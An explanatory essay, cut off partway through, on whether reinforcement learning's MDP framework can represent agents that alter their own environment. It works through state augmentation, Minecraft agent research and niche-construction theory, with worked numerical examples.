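# Can Reinforcement Learning Model Agents That Change Their Own Environment and the Data They Learn From?

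## The standard model of agent and environment

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, then receives a new situation and a number called the reward. Over many rounds, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Engineers use RL to play board games, control robots, pick the next video in an app and fine-tune language models. Its best-known success is probably AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this result to decades of work on search, sampling and learning.

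Go is an easy environment in one respect, because players cannot change its rules. In many of the places where people now want to use RL, the agent can change how its environment behaves. A recommender can change what its users like, and a robot can wear out the machinery it works with. Whether the mathematics of RL still applies in these cases depends on exactly what its definitions hold fixed, so they need some care.

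The mathematics splits the world in two. The agent is the part that chooses actions. The environment is everything else that determines what the agent observes and what reward it gets. The line between them rarely follows the casing of a machine: a robot's motors and sensors normally count as environment, because the agent can send them commands but cannot set them at will, and so does the mechanism that computes the reward. (Real agents sit inside the world they act on, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object.)

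Time runs in steps. At step t the environment is in some state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns a reward r_t and moves to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, written π(a|s): the probability of action a in state s. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

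The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one after 17 steps is worth 0.84. With γ = 0, the agent is myopic and counts only the immediate reward. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under policy π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as that of any other policy.

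Together these pieces make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of the field. It is a tuple, here in the notation of *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023):

(S, A, P, R, μ₀, γ)

S is the set of states, and A is the set of actions. The transition function P gives the probability P(s′|s, a) of each next state s′, R is the reward function, and μ₀ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next, so knowing how the agent reached that state adds nothing to the prediction. Whether this holds depends more on what the state includes than on the world. A photograph of a ball in flight is not a Markov state because it leaves out the ball's speed and direction. Including them makes the state approximately Markov.

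Often the agent cannot see the whole state. For example, a robot in a maze may see a door that looks the same in a dozen corridors. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) handles this by adding a set of observations O and a function Z that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The tuple becomes (S, A, P, r, O, Z, γ), as in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), where r is the reward function. The world is still an MDP, but the agent has to work from a belief, which assigns a probability to each state given everything the agent has seen and done. Computing the best policy this way is intractable for all but small problems.

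If P and R are known, finding a good policy is a matter of calculation. Usually they are not, and the agent has to learn from experience. Q-learning, a classic method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is a small step size. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the best estimate in the next state is 10. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and with α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward the target, to 5.5. Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the parameters of the policy directly. They raise the probability of actions that led to better returns than usual.

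### What changes and what stays fixed

RL allows the state of the environment to change but assumes that the rule governing those changes stays fixed. Every move in chess changes the board, and a player who gives up her queen has changed her situation for the rest of the game. An MDP can represent these changes. It assumes only that the same move in the same position leads to the same probabilities over next positions, on the first day of training and on the last. This assumption is part of stationarity, which means that the transition probabilities P and the reward function R do not vary over time.

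Chess also shows how easily stationarity fails. From one player's side, the next state is the board after the opponent replies, so the opponent is part of P. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) lists chess among the problems that are already Markov, provided the opponent is static. An opponent who studies the player's past games may answer the same move in the same position differently in June than in January.

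Learning algorithms rely on this assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) lists it, along with bounded rewards, as a condition for convergence to the optimal values. Q-learning needs it because each estimate is a running average of targets from different visits to the same state, and that average is meaningful only if all the visits sample the same distribution. The convergence proof also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A constant step size gives recent visits more weight, so the estimate can follow slow changes in the distribution but never fully settles.

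The assumption that an environment's rules stay fixed has become part of the field's vocabulary. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the environments used to train RL agents, defines an environment as the "immutable laws of the world", that is, S, A and P. It puts the reward, the starting states and the discount factor into a separate "task", so one maze can be used for many tasks. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticizes existing frameworks for ignoring the possibility that deploying a policy may change the rewards or the transitions.

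The standard reply is state augmentation, which means including in the state anything that changes. The chess opponent's knowledge of the player's games becomes part of the state, and the rule for how that knowledge grows stays fixed.

### Data that depend on the policy

RL does without another assumption that most of machine learning relies on. In supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels from examples, the usual theory assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that future cases will come from the same distribution. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example where this assumption fails. A program predicts congestion on a network link, the operator reroutes traffic because of the prediction, and the prediction is now wrong. The theory's guarantees no longer hold once using the predictor changes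 what it predicts.

An RL agent lives with something like this from the start. Leaving the rewards aside, the probability that it experiences a particular sequence of states and actions is

μ₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) P(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

Half of these factors come from the agent's own policy, so changing π changes the data even though P stays the same. The data are also not independent, since each state depends on the one before. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, describe an imaginary video app that always plays the topic its user has most often watched to the end. Such an app never discovers topics the user would like but has not yet seen. This is why RL algorithms explore, sometimes taking actions that do not look best.

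A shift in an agent's data does not show that the environment has changed, because the agent may only have moved to another part of it. Telling the two apart requires comparing what follows the same action in the same state at different times, which is possible only if the agent revisits some states.

### The whole past as the state

In the limiting case of state augmentation, a modeller includes the entire past in the state instead of deciding which parts matter. Murphy notes in a footnote that because this is always possible, the Markov assumption can be made without loss of generality.

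Hutter's 2014 paper defines the agent and environment formally. A history h_t is the full record of observations, rewards and actions up to step t. The environment is a function that takes the history and the latest action and gives a probability for each next observation and reward, P(o_{t+1}, r_{t+1} | h_t, a_t). The agent is a function from histories to actions. The environment need not be Markov or stationary, and Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the two functions are "not restricted in any way". *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) gives an example in which the actions could be keystrokes and the observations the pixels on a monitor, with an environment far more complex than the agent.

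The standard model covers almost any environment that reacts to an agent, because the environment's response can depend on the whole history of their interaction. A hinge may loosen each time the agent opens the door, and a customer may remember being cheated. The model also covers changes with outside causes, since the length of the history can serve as a clock. The definitions of agent and environment are so general that, as *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out, swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The reward breaks this symmetry. Environments that respond directly to the agent's policy or code, and not only to its past actions, are harder to fit into the model.

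Whether an environment is "non-stationary" therefore depends as much on the choice of state as on the environment itself. As the hinge loosens, the rule seems to change if the state records only whether the door is open, but it never changes if the state includes the whole past.

When the state is the whole history, each state occurs at most once in the life of the system, as Hutter (2000) accepts in his first paper on this model, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. With only two actions and two possible observations, 100 steps already allow more than 10⁶⁰ different histories. For a system with a camera and a screen, Hutter sets a lifetime of 2³² steps, about four billion, against 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of input and output. The optimal values still satisfy an equation, but each history's value depends on the values of longer histories that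 the agent has never met, and Q-learning has no repeated visits to a state to average over. If the environment's probabilities are known, a best policy still exists and a computer with enough time could find it, but the formulation by itself doesn't help an agent that must learn those probabilities from experience.

Compression helps by mapping histories to a small number of states that do recur. In bandit problems, where the agent picks repeatedly among a few options with unknown rewards, the history reduces to running counts. In classical physics, it reduces roughly to the last two observations, which together reveal speeds. Hutter's main result in 2014 is that even if the compressed process is not an MDP, a related MDP of the same size still yields a near-optimal policy, provided that the optimal values depend, at least approximately, on the compressed state alone. He suggests that this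 may be why algorithms built for MDPs sometimes work well outside them. Someone still has to find the map, though, and if the environment keeps changing in new ways, there may be no map to a small number of states.

### Three feedback loops

So far "the agent affects its environment" has covered several different things. In their 2022 white paper Gilbert and colleagues separate three loops.

In control feedback, the state determines the controller's action, which then affects the state. A thermostat reads the temperature, switches the furnace on, and reads a new temperature that its action helped produce. The rule it follows stays the same. Engineers built such devices long before RL.

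In behavioural feedback, an agent's experience changes its policy. For example, a smart thermostat uses data on how well it has held the temperature to adjust how quickly it turns on the furnace next time. The new policy produces new data, which shape the next policy. The white paper distinguishes RL from ordinary automatic control by this loop.

Exogenous feedback arises when the surrounding domain changes in response to the system. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's plain-language post on the same work, gives the example of a news recommender that maximises clicks. Its designers treat the supply of articles as a given, but the supply changes when editors notice which headlines get recommended and start writing clickbait.

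The post places the control and behavioural loops inside the mathematical definition of an RL agent and the exogenous loop outside it. But the editors are reacting to past recommendations, so a history-based environment can include them. They are outside only the particular MDP that the designers wrote down. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent able to predict such effects could in principle bring them into one of the other two loops. They doubt that this would work in practice, since the observations would have to be rich enough and the planning horizon long enough.

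### Three senses of "can model"

That disagreement is partly about what "model" means. The question of whether RL can model the news recommender combines three questions with different answers.

The formalism can express this situation if the state includes the editors' current habits and the transition function describes how those habits respond to what the recommender promotes.

Whether an algorithm can learn to act well in this environment is much less certain. The shift in headlines may take a year and happen only once, the recommender receives data on clicks but not on newsroom meetings, and a learner with a small discount factor would give the effect almost no weight.

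The formalism ranks outcomes only by their return. If the reward is clicks and clickbait draws more of them, the world with worse headlines counts as better by definition. Readers may well disagree, but their objection doesn't affect the calculation unless someone includes it in the reward function.

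## Changing the world as changing its state: the Minecraft case

Minecraft is a video game set in a landscape of one-metre blocks. Players can break blocks, carry them away and place them elsewhere, so they can dig a mine into a hill or build a bridge over a river. If RL could not represent agents that alter their world, the problem should appear in Minecraft.

State augmentation, the main defence of RL, rests on two premises. First, a modeller can record in the state whatever the agent changes. Second, once the modeller does this, the next state follows from the current state and action by a fixed rule. If both hold, an agent that modifies its world is an ordinary MDP agent, and the existing theory covers it.

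Minecraft fits both premises about as well as any world could. The game records every block, and its program stays the same when a player builds a house. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build working devices, writes the game's dynamics as a single rule, s_{t+1} ~ τ(· | s_t). Under this rule, the state of the world at each tick (a twentieth of a second) depends only on its state at the previous tick and on chance.

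The agent cannot always see the changes it has made to the world. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) gave their agent DreamerV3 a 64-by-64-pixel image, a count of the items it carried and a few gauges such as health and hunger. A bridge behind the player is part of the state but not of the observation. The agent therefore faces a POMDP and needs some memory of what it has built.

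The second premise is safe only as long as the agent cannot access the program that runs the world. Minetest, an open-source engine for games of this kind, lets anyone rewrite its physics through a modding interface, and EleutherAI, a research group, built an RL environment on it partly for that reason. If an agent gained access to that interface, the defence would still hold formally, because the modeller could include the physics code in the state and treat the engine that executes it as the fixed rule. But hardly anything the agent had learned about blocks would need to stay true, and the fixed rule would be of little help to it.

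### A bridge in the state

Suppose an agent lives beside a river and has errands on the other side. Walking round takes 10 steps. Building a bridge takes 15 steps, and each crossing then takes 2. The state needs two parts, (x, b), where x is the bank the agent is on and b is a bit that equals 1 if the bridge stands and 0 if it doesn't. With x′ for the opposite bank, the rules are:

- walk: (x, b) → (x′, b), in 10 steps
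- build: (x, 0) → (x, 1), in 15 steps
- cross: (x, 1) → (x′, 1), in 2 steps

These rules never change, however often the agent builds. Without the bit, the same step towards the water would sometimes lead to the other bank and sometimes into the river, and the environment would look non-stationary. (If the model treats each of the 15 building steps as a separate action, b has to become a count of finished planks, from 0 to 15.)

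For n crossings, walking takes 10n steps and building takes 15 + 2n. Walking takes fewer steps for one crossing (10 against 17), but building takes fewer for two (19 against 20) and for ten (35 against 100). An agent that loses a point per step and has to cross at least twice should build, and any method that solves the MDP will produce a policy that does so.

If the world instead resets after each crossing and the bridge disappears, every episode has n = 1. Building is then worse than walking, by 17 to 10, so walking is the optimal policy and the agent never learns to build. The river and the planks work as before. The reset changes only when an episode ends and where the next one begins, which Luo and colleagues would class as a change of task rather than of environment.

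Discounting can have the same effect without any resets. Suppose the agent goes back and forth forever and receives a reward of 1 each time it arrives. With γ = 0.9, building first has a return of 0.98 and walking has 0.59. With γ = 0.8, building has 0.08 and walking has 0.15, so the agent keeps walking round the river forever. Building has the higher return only when γ is above about 0.86.

### The cost in size

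The bridge needed only one extra bit because someone knew in advance that a bridge at that spot would matter. Minecraft lets players put blocks almost anywhere, so the state has to include the contents of every cell. A region of 10 by 10 by 10 cells, each filled or empty, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or roughly 10³⁰¹. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly larger region, 11 by 10 by 10 cells, in a simplified Minecraft with ten block types, including air. That region has 10¹¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements of blocks, not counting the players' positions.

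The transition function is still short. Placing or breaking a block changes one cell, and the rule for doing so is the same everywhere. But learning is difficult because, as with whole histories, an agent building something new will almost never see the same state twice. In practice, agents use neural networks, which respond to similar scenes in similar ways. The convergence guarantee then no longer holds, and the agent can make mistakes where a small difference matters, such as one missing block in a bridge.

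### Changes that the agent cannot undo

Learning from repeated visits also requires that the agent can return. An environment is ergodic if the agent can still get back to every relevant state, whatever has happened. The river world is ergodic if the agent can also take the bridge down. Minecraft as a whole is not, because a mined vein of ore doesn't grow back and lava destroys whatever falls into it. An MDP can represent such one-way changes, but an agent that learns by trial and error may use up its only chance to try something. From then on, it learns only about the part of the world it can still reach.

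Designers usually get round this with resets. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) measured how much a learner depends on resets in a set of small worlds. In one task, the agent moves about an 8 by 8 grid, gathers lettuce and carrots, and combines them into a salad. Some agents trained with a reset after each completed task or after 200 steps, while others trained in one continuous run. On the same 100 test problems, the agents trained with resets solved 12 percent and those trained without them solved none. The agents without resets often ended up in corners of the map or in areas with no ingredients.

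An agent in a corner can presumably walk out, so ergodicity in the strict sense may not have failed. But the agents seldom walked out, and being in corners came to make up much of their experience.

When the ingredients grew in new places more often, agents without resets solved 70 percent of the test problems, and agents with resets solved 95 percent. Co-Reyes and colleagues explain that a changing world acts as a kind of soft reset, putting the agent into situations it would not have reached by itself. Too much change hurt performance because it made long plans useless. In another task, the agent hunts deer, some of which approach it while others run away. As it eats the easy ones, only the difficult ones remain. The agent's own irreversible effect on the world thus gives it easy lessons before hard ones. Agents trained this way did better in the original, harder world than agents given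 extra rewards for partial progress.

Resets also wipe out unfinished work. Suppose an untrained agent at the river lays a plank at each step with probability one half and otherwise does nothing useful. If the planks stay, it completes the bridge after 30 steps on average. If the world resets every 20 steps, it completes the bridge in about 2 percent of episodes, and it has correspondingly few chances to discover what a bridge is good for. (Rules may also drift from one episode to the next, and a bit that goes back to zero at each reset cannot record that.)

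### Structures that pay off late

Even in a world that keeps its changes, the agent faces the problem of credit assignment: it has to work out that a plank it laid long ago made today's quick crossing possible. Basic Q-learning moves value back one step per visit. The first time the agent builds and crosses, only the estimate for the last step goes up, and it takes 17 passes through the whole sequence before the estimate for laying the first plank rises.

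In a world that never resets, however, the agent lays the first plank only once, because the bridge stays up. It then gets no further chance to update its estimate of a first plank's value, which it will need at the next river. Algorithms that store their experience and train on it again, as DreamerV3 does, can keep updating the estimate. Resets also help, if each episode is long enough for several crossings.

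Discounting sets a harder limit. DreamerV3 acts 20 times a second with γ = 0.997, so a reward that arrives after one minute has 2.7 percent of its full weight. After ten minutes, half a day in the game, the weight is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a shelter the agent builds at noon and needs at midnight adds practically nothing to its return. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to find a diamond, and a reward that far away would have a weight of 5 × 10⁻³².

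The intermediate rewards that designers add therefore matter a great deal. EleutherAI found that PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, could not learn even to chop wood in Minetest without help. It succeeded once the researchers reduced the set of actions, held the digging key down permanently and rewarded the agent for things like having a tree in view.

### Agents that collect items

Most research on Minecraft agents has been about obtaining items, especially diamonds. Microsoft opened the game to researchers in 2016 with a version called Malmo. MineRL, a set of environments built on Malmo, hosted diamond competitions from 2019 to 2021 and supplied recordings of human play. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT, 2022) obtained diamonds after first learning to imitate people. According to *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), VPT learned from about 2,000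 hours of play by paid contractors, with their key presses recorded, and then from some 230,000 hours of RL in the game.

DreamerV3 needed no human data. It learns a model that predicts what its actions will lead to and trains its policy on imagined sequences from that model. In each episode, the agent received a reward of +1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log and a plank up to an iron pickaxe and a diamond, with tiny adjustments for health. In all ten training runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. By the end, it was getting diamonds in 0.4 percent of episodes.

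The agent felled trees and dug shafts on the way to a diamond, but it was rewarded for the items that entered its inventory, not for the state in which it left the landscape. Each episode took place in a newly generated world and ended after at most 30 minutes, so the agent's changes never lasted longer than that. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* explains that the team used new worlds because it wanted DreamerV3 to learn general rules rather than get used to one particular configuration.

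Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without interacting with the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it instead on 2,541 hours of recorded play, partly because resetting the scene is difficult for real robots. They then tested it in 1,000 one-hour episodes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of them and obtained a diamond in 0.7 percent. VPT's offline version, trained on far more video, got no further than sticks, which it obtained in 53 percent of episodes.

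Progress since then has been quick. Ryu and colleagues' system, Mirror, obtains diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4 when both learn from recordings that include key presses. Mirror can also learn without rewards or recorded key presses. One model generates a short video of what should happen next, and a second predicts the actions that would produce it, then trains on what those actions actually did. Mirror progressed as far as an iron pickaxe this way. Each round of data collection begins with a reset. *Embodied Graph* (2026) introduces an agent that found diamonds within 5 million steps, which no other agent in the same test did, including DreamerV3.

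Minecraft benchmarks for agents that plan with language models mostly follow the same pattern. The 70 tasks in *MineEvolve* (2026) follow the game's tech tree from wooden tools to diamond tools and armour. In *StructAgent* (2026), an episode ends as soon as the agent reaches its milestone, or after 10 to 15 minutes, and whatever the agent has built is then lost. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) sets a much longer task, killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, but its 24 milestones are still things to mine, craft, pick up or kill.

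These scores are good evidence that RL and related methods can handle long sequences of actions in a world of blocks, but poor evidence about building, because a player can do well at every one of these tasks without leaving any structure behind.

### Agents that build

In some tasks, the agent uses what it changed at one stage to complete the next. *Attacca* (2026) describes a chain of stages in which the agent scoops up water, pours it at a marked site, mines the resulting obsidian, completes a portal frame and lights it. The world's state carries over from stage to stage, but only within one run.

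In other tasks, changing the world is the goal. One task in BASALT, a competition with deliberately vague objectives, is to make a beautiful waterfall and take a nice picture of it. No one has written a reward function for this task. Mirror learned it from videos of people doing it and five hours of its own play. It is the first system to complete the task at all without hand-written rules.

Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a reward function for building. In their game, a human and an AI assistant build a house together, but only the human sees the plan. The reward is the reduction in edit distance, the smallest number of blocks they would have to place or break to turn the current structure into the planned one. A correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. Each episode lasts at most 1,500 steps, and the next begins with a new house from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

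PPO easily learns to build a house when it is given the plan, but it failed as an assistant that had to infer the plan. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. The AssistanceZero algorithm instead learns to predict the plan and the human's next actions, and uses those predictions to search ahead. Working with a simulated human, it built 27 percent of the house and reduced the human's place and break actions from 200 to 158. In a study, 16 participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant.

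This task rewards lasting changes to the world, and the state augmentation argument applies to it without difficulty. But the agent receives its reward as it places each block, based on how closely the structure matches a plan. A roof earns reward because the plan includes one, and the agent never has to shelter under it. The task therefore lacks what made the bridge example hard, which was that the bridge's value came from later crossings.

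*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* comes closer, since it grades what a structure does. The agent builds a device and submits the finished world. A script then applies a stimulus, such as pressing a button, and a checker tracks the result tick by tick. The agent has stopped acting by then, so the grade depends only on the world it left behind. *MineCEraft* (2026) also sets construction tasks with physical and engineering constraints, and it rules out the floating blocks that earlier building benchmarks allowed. However, an agent that stops acting when the test begins gets no experience of relying on what it built.

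If an agent plans inside a learned model, that model also has to preserve the structures the agent builds. Hafner and colleagues tested this by having a person play inside Dreamer 4's model, with tasks such as building a three-by-three wall of planks. In Oasis, an earlier model, large structures the player had never built soon appeared after the player placed a few blocks. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in Oasis. But the context of Dreamer 4's model covers only 9.6 seconds. If the player walks away from the wall for longer than that, the game's state still contains the wall, but the model has no record from which to redraw it. The first premise of the defence therefore holds in Minecraft but not in the learned model where the agent trains.

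### One world without resets

In October 2026 Google DeepMind put four agents based on its Gemini 4 model in a shared Minecraft world with the goal of killing the Ender Dragon. They took 27 hours and 14 minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. They died 605 times, and the world kept its state after each death.

The agents got no credit for building, but they built anyway. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that one agent built shelters for fighting Endermen, tall creatures that drop an item the agents needed. PlayGround.ru's *Команда из четырех ИИ-агентов Gemini 4 Argon полностью прошла Minecraft* adds that the shelters were exactly two blocks high, which keeps out a creature three blocks tall. The dragon was harder to beat because ten crystals on high towers kept healing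 it, and the agents died 69 times in that fight. Then one agent thought of stacking dirt into pillars to reach the crystals. The agents had destroyed all ten 4 hours and 40 minutes later, and they killed the dragon 39 minutes after that.

This run gives little evidence about whether an RL agent could learn to build from reward, because the agents were language models that wrote short programs and kept their lessons in shared notes and reusable code. It does show how much it matters how long a world lasts. A month earlier, an engineer had combined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a fast decision model, and killed the dragon in 8 minutes and 43 seconds. ASCII.jp's *AIがマイクラのラスボスを8分43秒で討伐* (2026) notes that the engineer had picked the world and the route beforehand and had set the difficulty to Peaceful. With a known route and under nine minutes to play, there is hardly time for a shelter to be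 worth the effort, just as a bridge was not worth building for someone who had to cross the river once.

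## What an altered environment gives back to the agent

An agent that builds a bridge benefits only when it crosses the bridge later. Biologists study a similar pattern over much longer periods, which they call niche construction. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, define it as the process in which organisms actively modify their own or each other's niches, where a niche is the sum of the selection pressures on a population. Beavers that dam a stream create a pond, which favours beavers with waterproof coats and webbed feet. The dam can outlast the beavers that built it, so their descendants can inherit the pond as well as genes. Laland and colleagues call this ecological inheritance.

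Earthworms' bodies dry out easily and are better suited to water than to land. As Fogarty (2024) explains in *Niche Construction*, they survive on land because their burrowing and mucus keep the soil around them moist. They have changed the soil to suit their bodies more than their bodies have adapted to the soil.

The theory's founders also count moving somewhere else as niche construction, since an animal in a new place faces new selection pressures. For RL it is better to separate moving from altering the environment, as Aaby and Ramsey do in *Three Kinds of Niche Construction*. A deer that climbs a mountain in summer for better grass changes only its relation to the grass, but the trail it treads on the way changes the mountain, and the next deer will find it there. An MDP represents both the climb and the trail as changes of state, but only the trail changes anything besides the agent's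 position.

### Whether the idea adds anything

*The Niche Construction Perspective* (2014), by Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, sets out where one advocate of the theory and four sceptics disagree. Both sides accept that organisms alter their surroundings. In one example, genes that let adults digest lactose became common where people took up dairy farming. The sceptics define evolution as change in gene frequencies and hold that only selection, drift, mutation and migration produce it. On their view, dairy farming changed the conditions, as a shift in climate might have done, and natural selection then made the genes common.

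Laland, the advocate, replies that farming differs from the climate because people directed it and kept it up for generations, so the environment and the population changed together. In mathematical models of such cases, populations can respond late to a change in selection or keep evolving in the old direction for a while after it.

Both sides accept that standard theory could in principle handle all of this. The sceptics ask for a prediction that standard theory could not accommodate, and Laland does not supply one. He claims that the idea leads biologists to study things they would otherwise neglect, such as the effects of a dam on beavers born long after its builders died. A 2026 review, *From natural theology to the extended synthesis*, still lists a lack of new predictions among the criticisms of the wider programme that includes niche construction.

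The sceptics seem right on the formal point, but their answer, like state augmentation, requires someone to think of the dam or the bridge first.

### Construction as an evolving trait

Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, simulated a population in which niche construction is itself a gene. Their world is a row of niches, and a single number describes the condition of each. The higher the number, the more individuals the niche can hold. Every individual has four genes: the condition it prefers, how far from that condition it can live, its mutation rate, and an amount a, positive or negative, that it adds to the niche where it reproduces. The constructed part b of a niche's condition changes from one generation to the next like this:

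b_new = 0.5 × b_old + the sum of a over all individuals that reproduced there

If a population adds the same total A in every generation, b levels off at 2A. Five generations after the population leaves, only 3 percent of its changes remain.

When the world had a single niche, the population died out in all ten runs. It pushed the niche's condition up in five runs and down in the other five, each time faster than individuals could adapt. Extinctions fell to four runs in ten with 20 niches, three with 50 and two with 100. With more niches, a population could leave one it had spoiled and return once the damage had faded. One population moved back and forth like this for many generations before a period of positive construction drove it extinct.

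Neither individuals nor selection looks ahead in this model, because an individual's a is fixed at birth, whatever the state of its niche, and selection acts only on who reproduces now. An RL agent can learn that a change to its environment gains more reward than it loses, but an altered environment can also help an agent that has not learned this.

### Trails as memory

A walker who drops breadcrumbs doesn't have to remember the route. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, put this idea into the mathematics of RL. They define an artifact as an observation o that guarantees an earlier, different observation o′:

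P(O_t′ = o′ | O_t = o) = 1, for some t′ < t

One example is a reader who folds down the corner of a page. Whenever she sees the folded corner, she can be certain she once saw the page unfolded.

Their main theorem is that an agent can shorten its record of the past when the record contains an artifact. Let H be a history with m observations, at least one of them an artifact. Then there is a history H′ with m − 1 observations such that

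I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′)

I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that H′ is as good as H for predicting the next observation.

To prove this, suppose the reader sees the page unfolded at step 2 and folded at step 5, and let H′ be H without the observation at step 2. The information in H equals the information in H′ plus whatever the deleted observation adds. It adds nothing, because it follows with certainty from the observation at step 5. Each additional artifact that guarantees a different earlier observation allows one more deletion.

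An artifact must guarantee that the earlier observation occurred, so a footprint that might be someone else's doesn't qualify. The proof also requires the artifact to determine the step at which the deleted observation occurred. But the agent need not have changed anything. If an agent starts outside a house with one door, seeing the kitchen guarantees that it saw the door earlier, so the kitchen is an artifact too.

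The experiments measure a different kind of memory, the number of adjustable weights an agent needs to do well. The agent searches for a goal in a grid of 13 by 13 cells, each marked with a faint pattern of random specks. It sees its own cell and the eight around it as an image of 24 by 24 pixels. The image doesn't show the walls, the goal or the agent's position. The only reward is +1 for reaching the goal, after which the agent returns to the start.

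Most of the tests use a simple form of Q-learning in which the estimate for each action is a weighted sum of the pixels. Martin and colleagues varied the agent's size by cropping the image, from 4 by 4 pixels (16 weights per action) up to the full image (576 weights per action). The agent responds only to the current image, so it cannot use anything out of view. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs for agents that saw only specks, agents that also saw a line along the shortest path, and agents that saw their own fading trail.

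| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path | Own trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

When the shortest path was visible, an agent with 16 weights earned more than three times as much reward as an agent with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced at most 48 weights per action in this comparison. The saving appears larger from their totals, since an agent without the path needed 256 weights to reach the same level.

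Still, a shortest path drawn by the experimenters is more like a signpost than a memory, because it contains information the agent never had. Other marks also helped. Agents with 256 weights that saw a randomly wandering path, or a scatter of circles, triangles and other shapes, did better than agents with 400 weights and no marks. The agents that saw these marks cannot simply have been following a line to the goal, so the marks probably made places easier to tell apart.

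The agent's own trail is the better test of whether an agent can store something in its environment. Each step draws eight pixels along the line the agent has just walked, and random erasure slowly removes them. The trail raised the average reward at all five agent sizes, though by only 4 percent for the largest. It counted as external memory only if a smaller agent with a trail did significantly better than a larger one without. This happened at one size, where an agent with 256 weights and a trail beat one with 400 weights and no trail. But the larger agent was easy to beat, because without a trail it did worse than the smaller one. The evidence that agents use their own trails as memory is therefore much weaker than the evidence that a ready-made path helps them.

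DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, also benefited from the shortest path, but it could not learn a good policy with the fading trail. It trains on stored experience, and many of its stored images presumably showed trails that had since disappeared. Replaying old experience helps an agent learn the value of a bridge that still stands, but here it hindered learning.

These agents left trails simply by walking. They received no reward for leaving a trail and had no separate action for doing so. An agent can thus use its environment as memory without intending to. Martin and colleagues leave open whether agents could learn to make useful marks on purpose.

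### Farming without a reward for farming

Farming is deliberate, unlike leaving a trail, because the farmer has to work now for a later harvest. *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether RL agents would discover farming by themselves.

The world is a 30-by-30 grid with a pond in the middle. Its three kinds of plant are a rare crop, a worthless weed that crowds out the crop, and a wild plant that appears at random and is worth 1 point. Summer and winter last 20 steps each. The crop and the weed scatter seeds in late summer and die when winter begins. After 1,024 steps, about 25 years, the world resets with agents and seeds in new random positions.

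The crop is valuable mainly when someone tends it. By the published formula, a fully grown crop plant is worth 0.5 × (1 + w) points, where w is the number of steps for which its soil has been wet that season. A dry crop plant is worth less than a wild plant, but one with ten wet steps is worth 5.5 points. Watered crops also spread more seed. A crop seed is less likely to sprout the more weed seeds share its cell.

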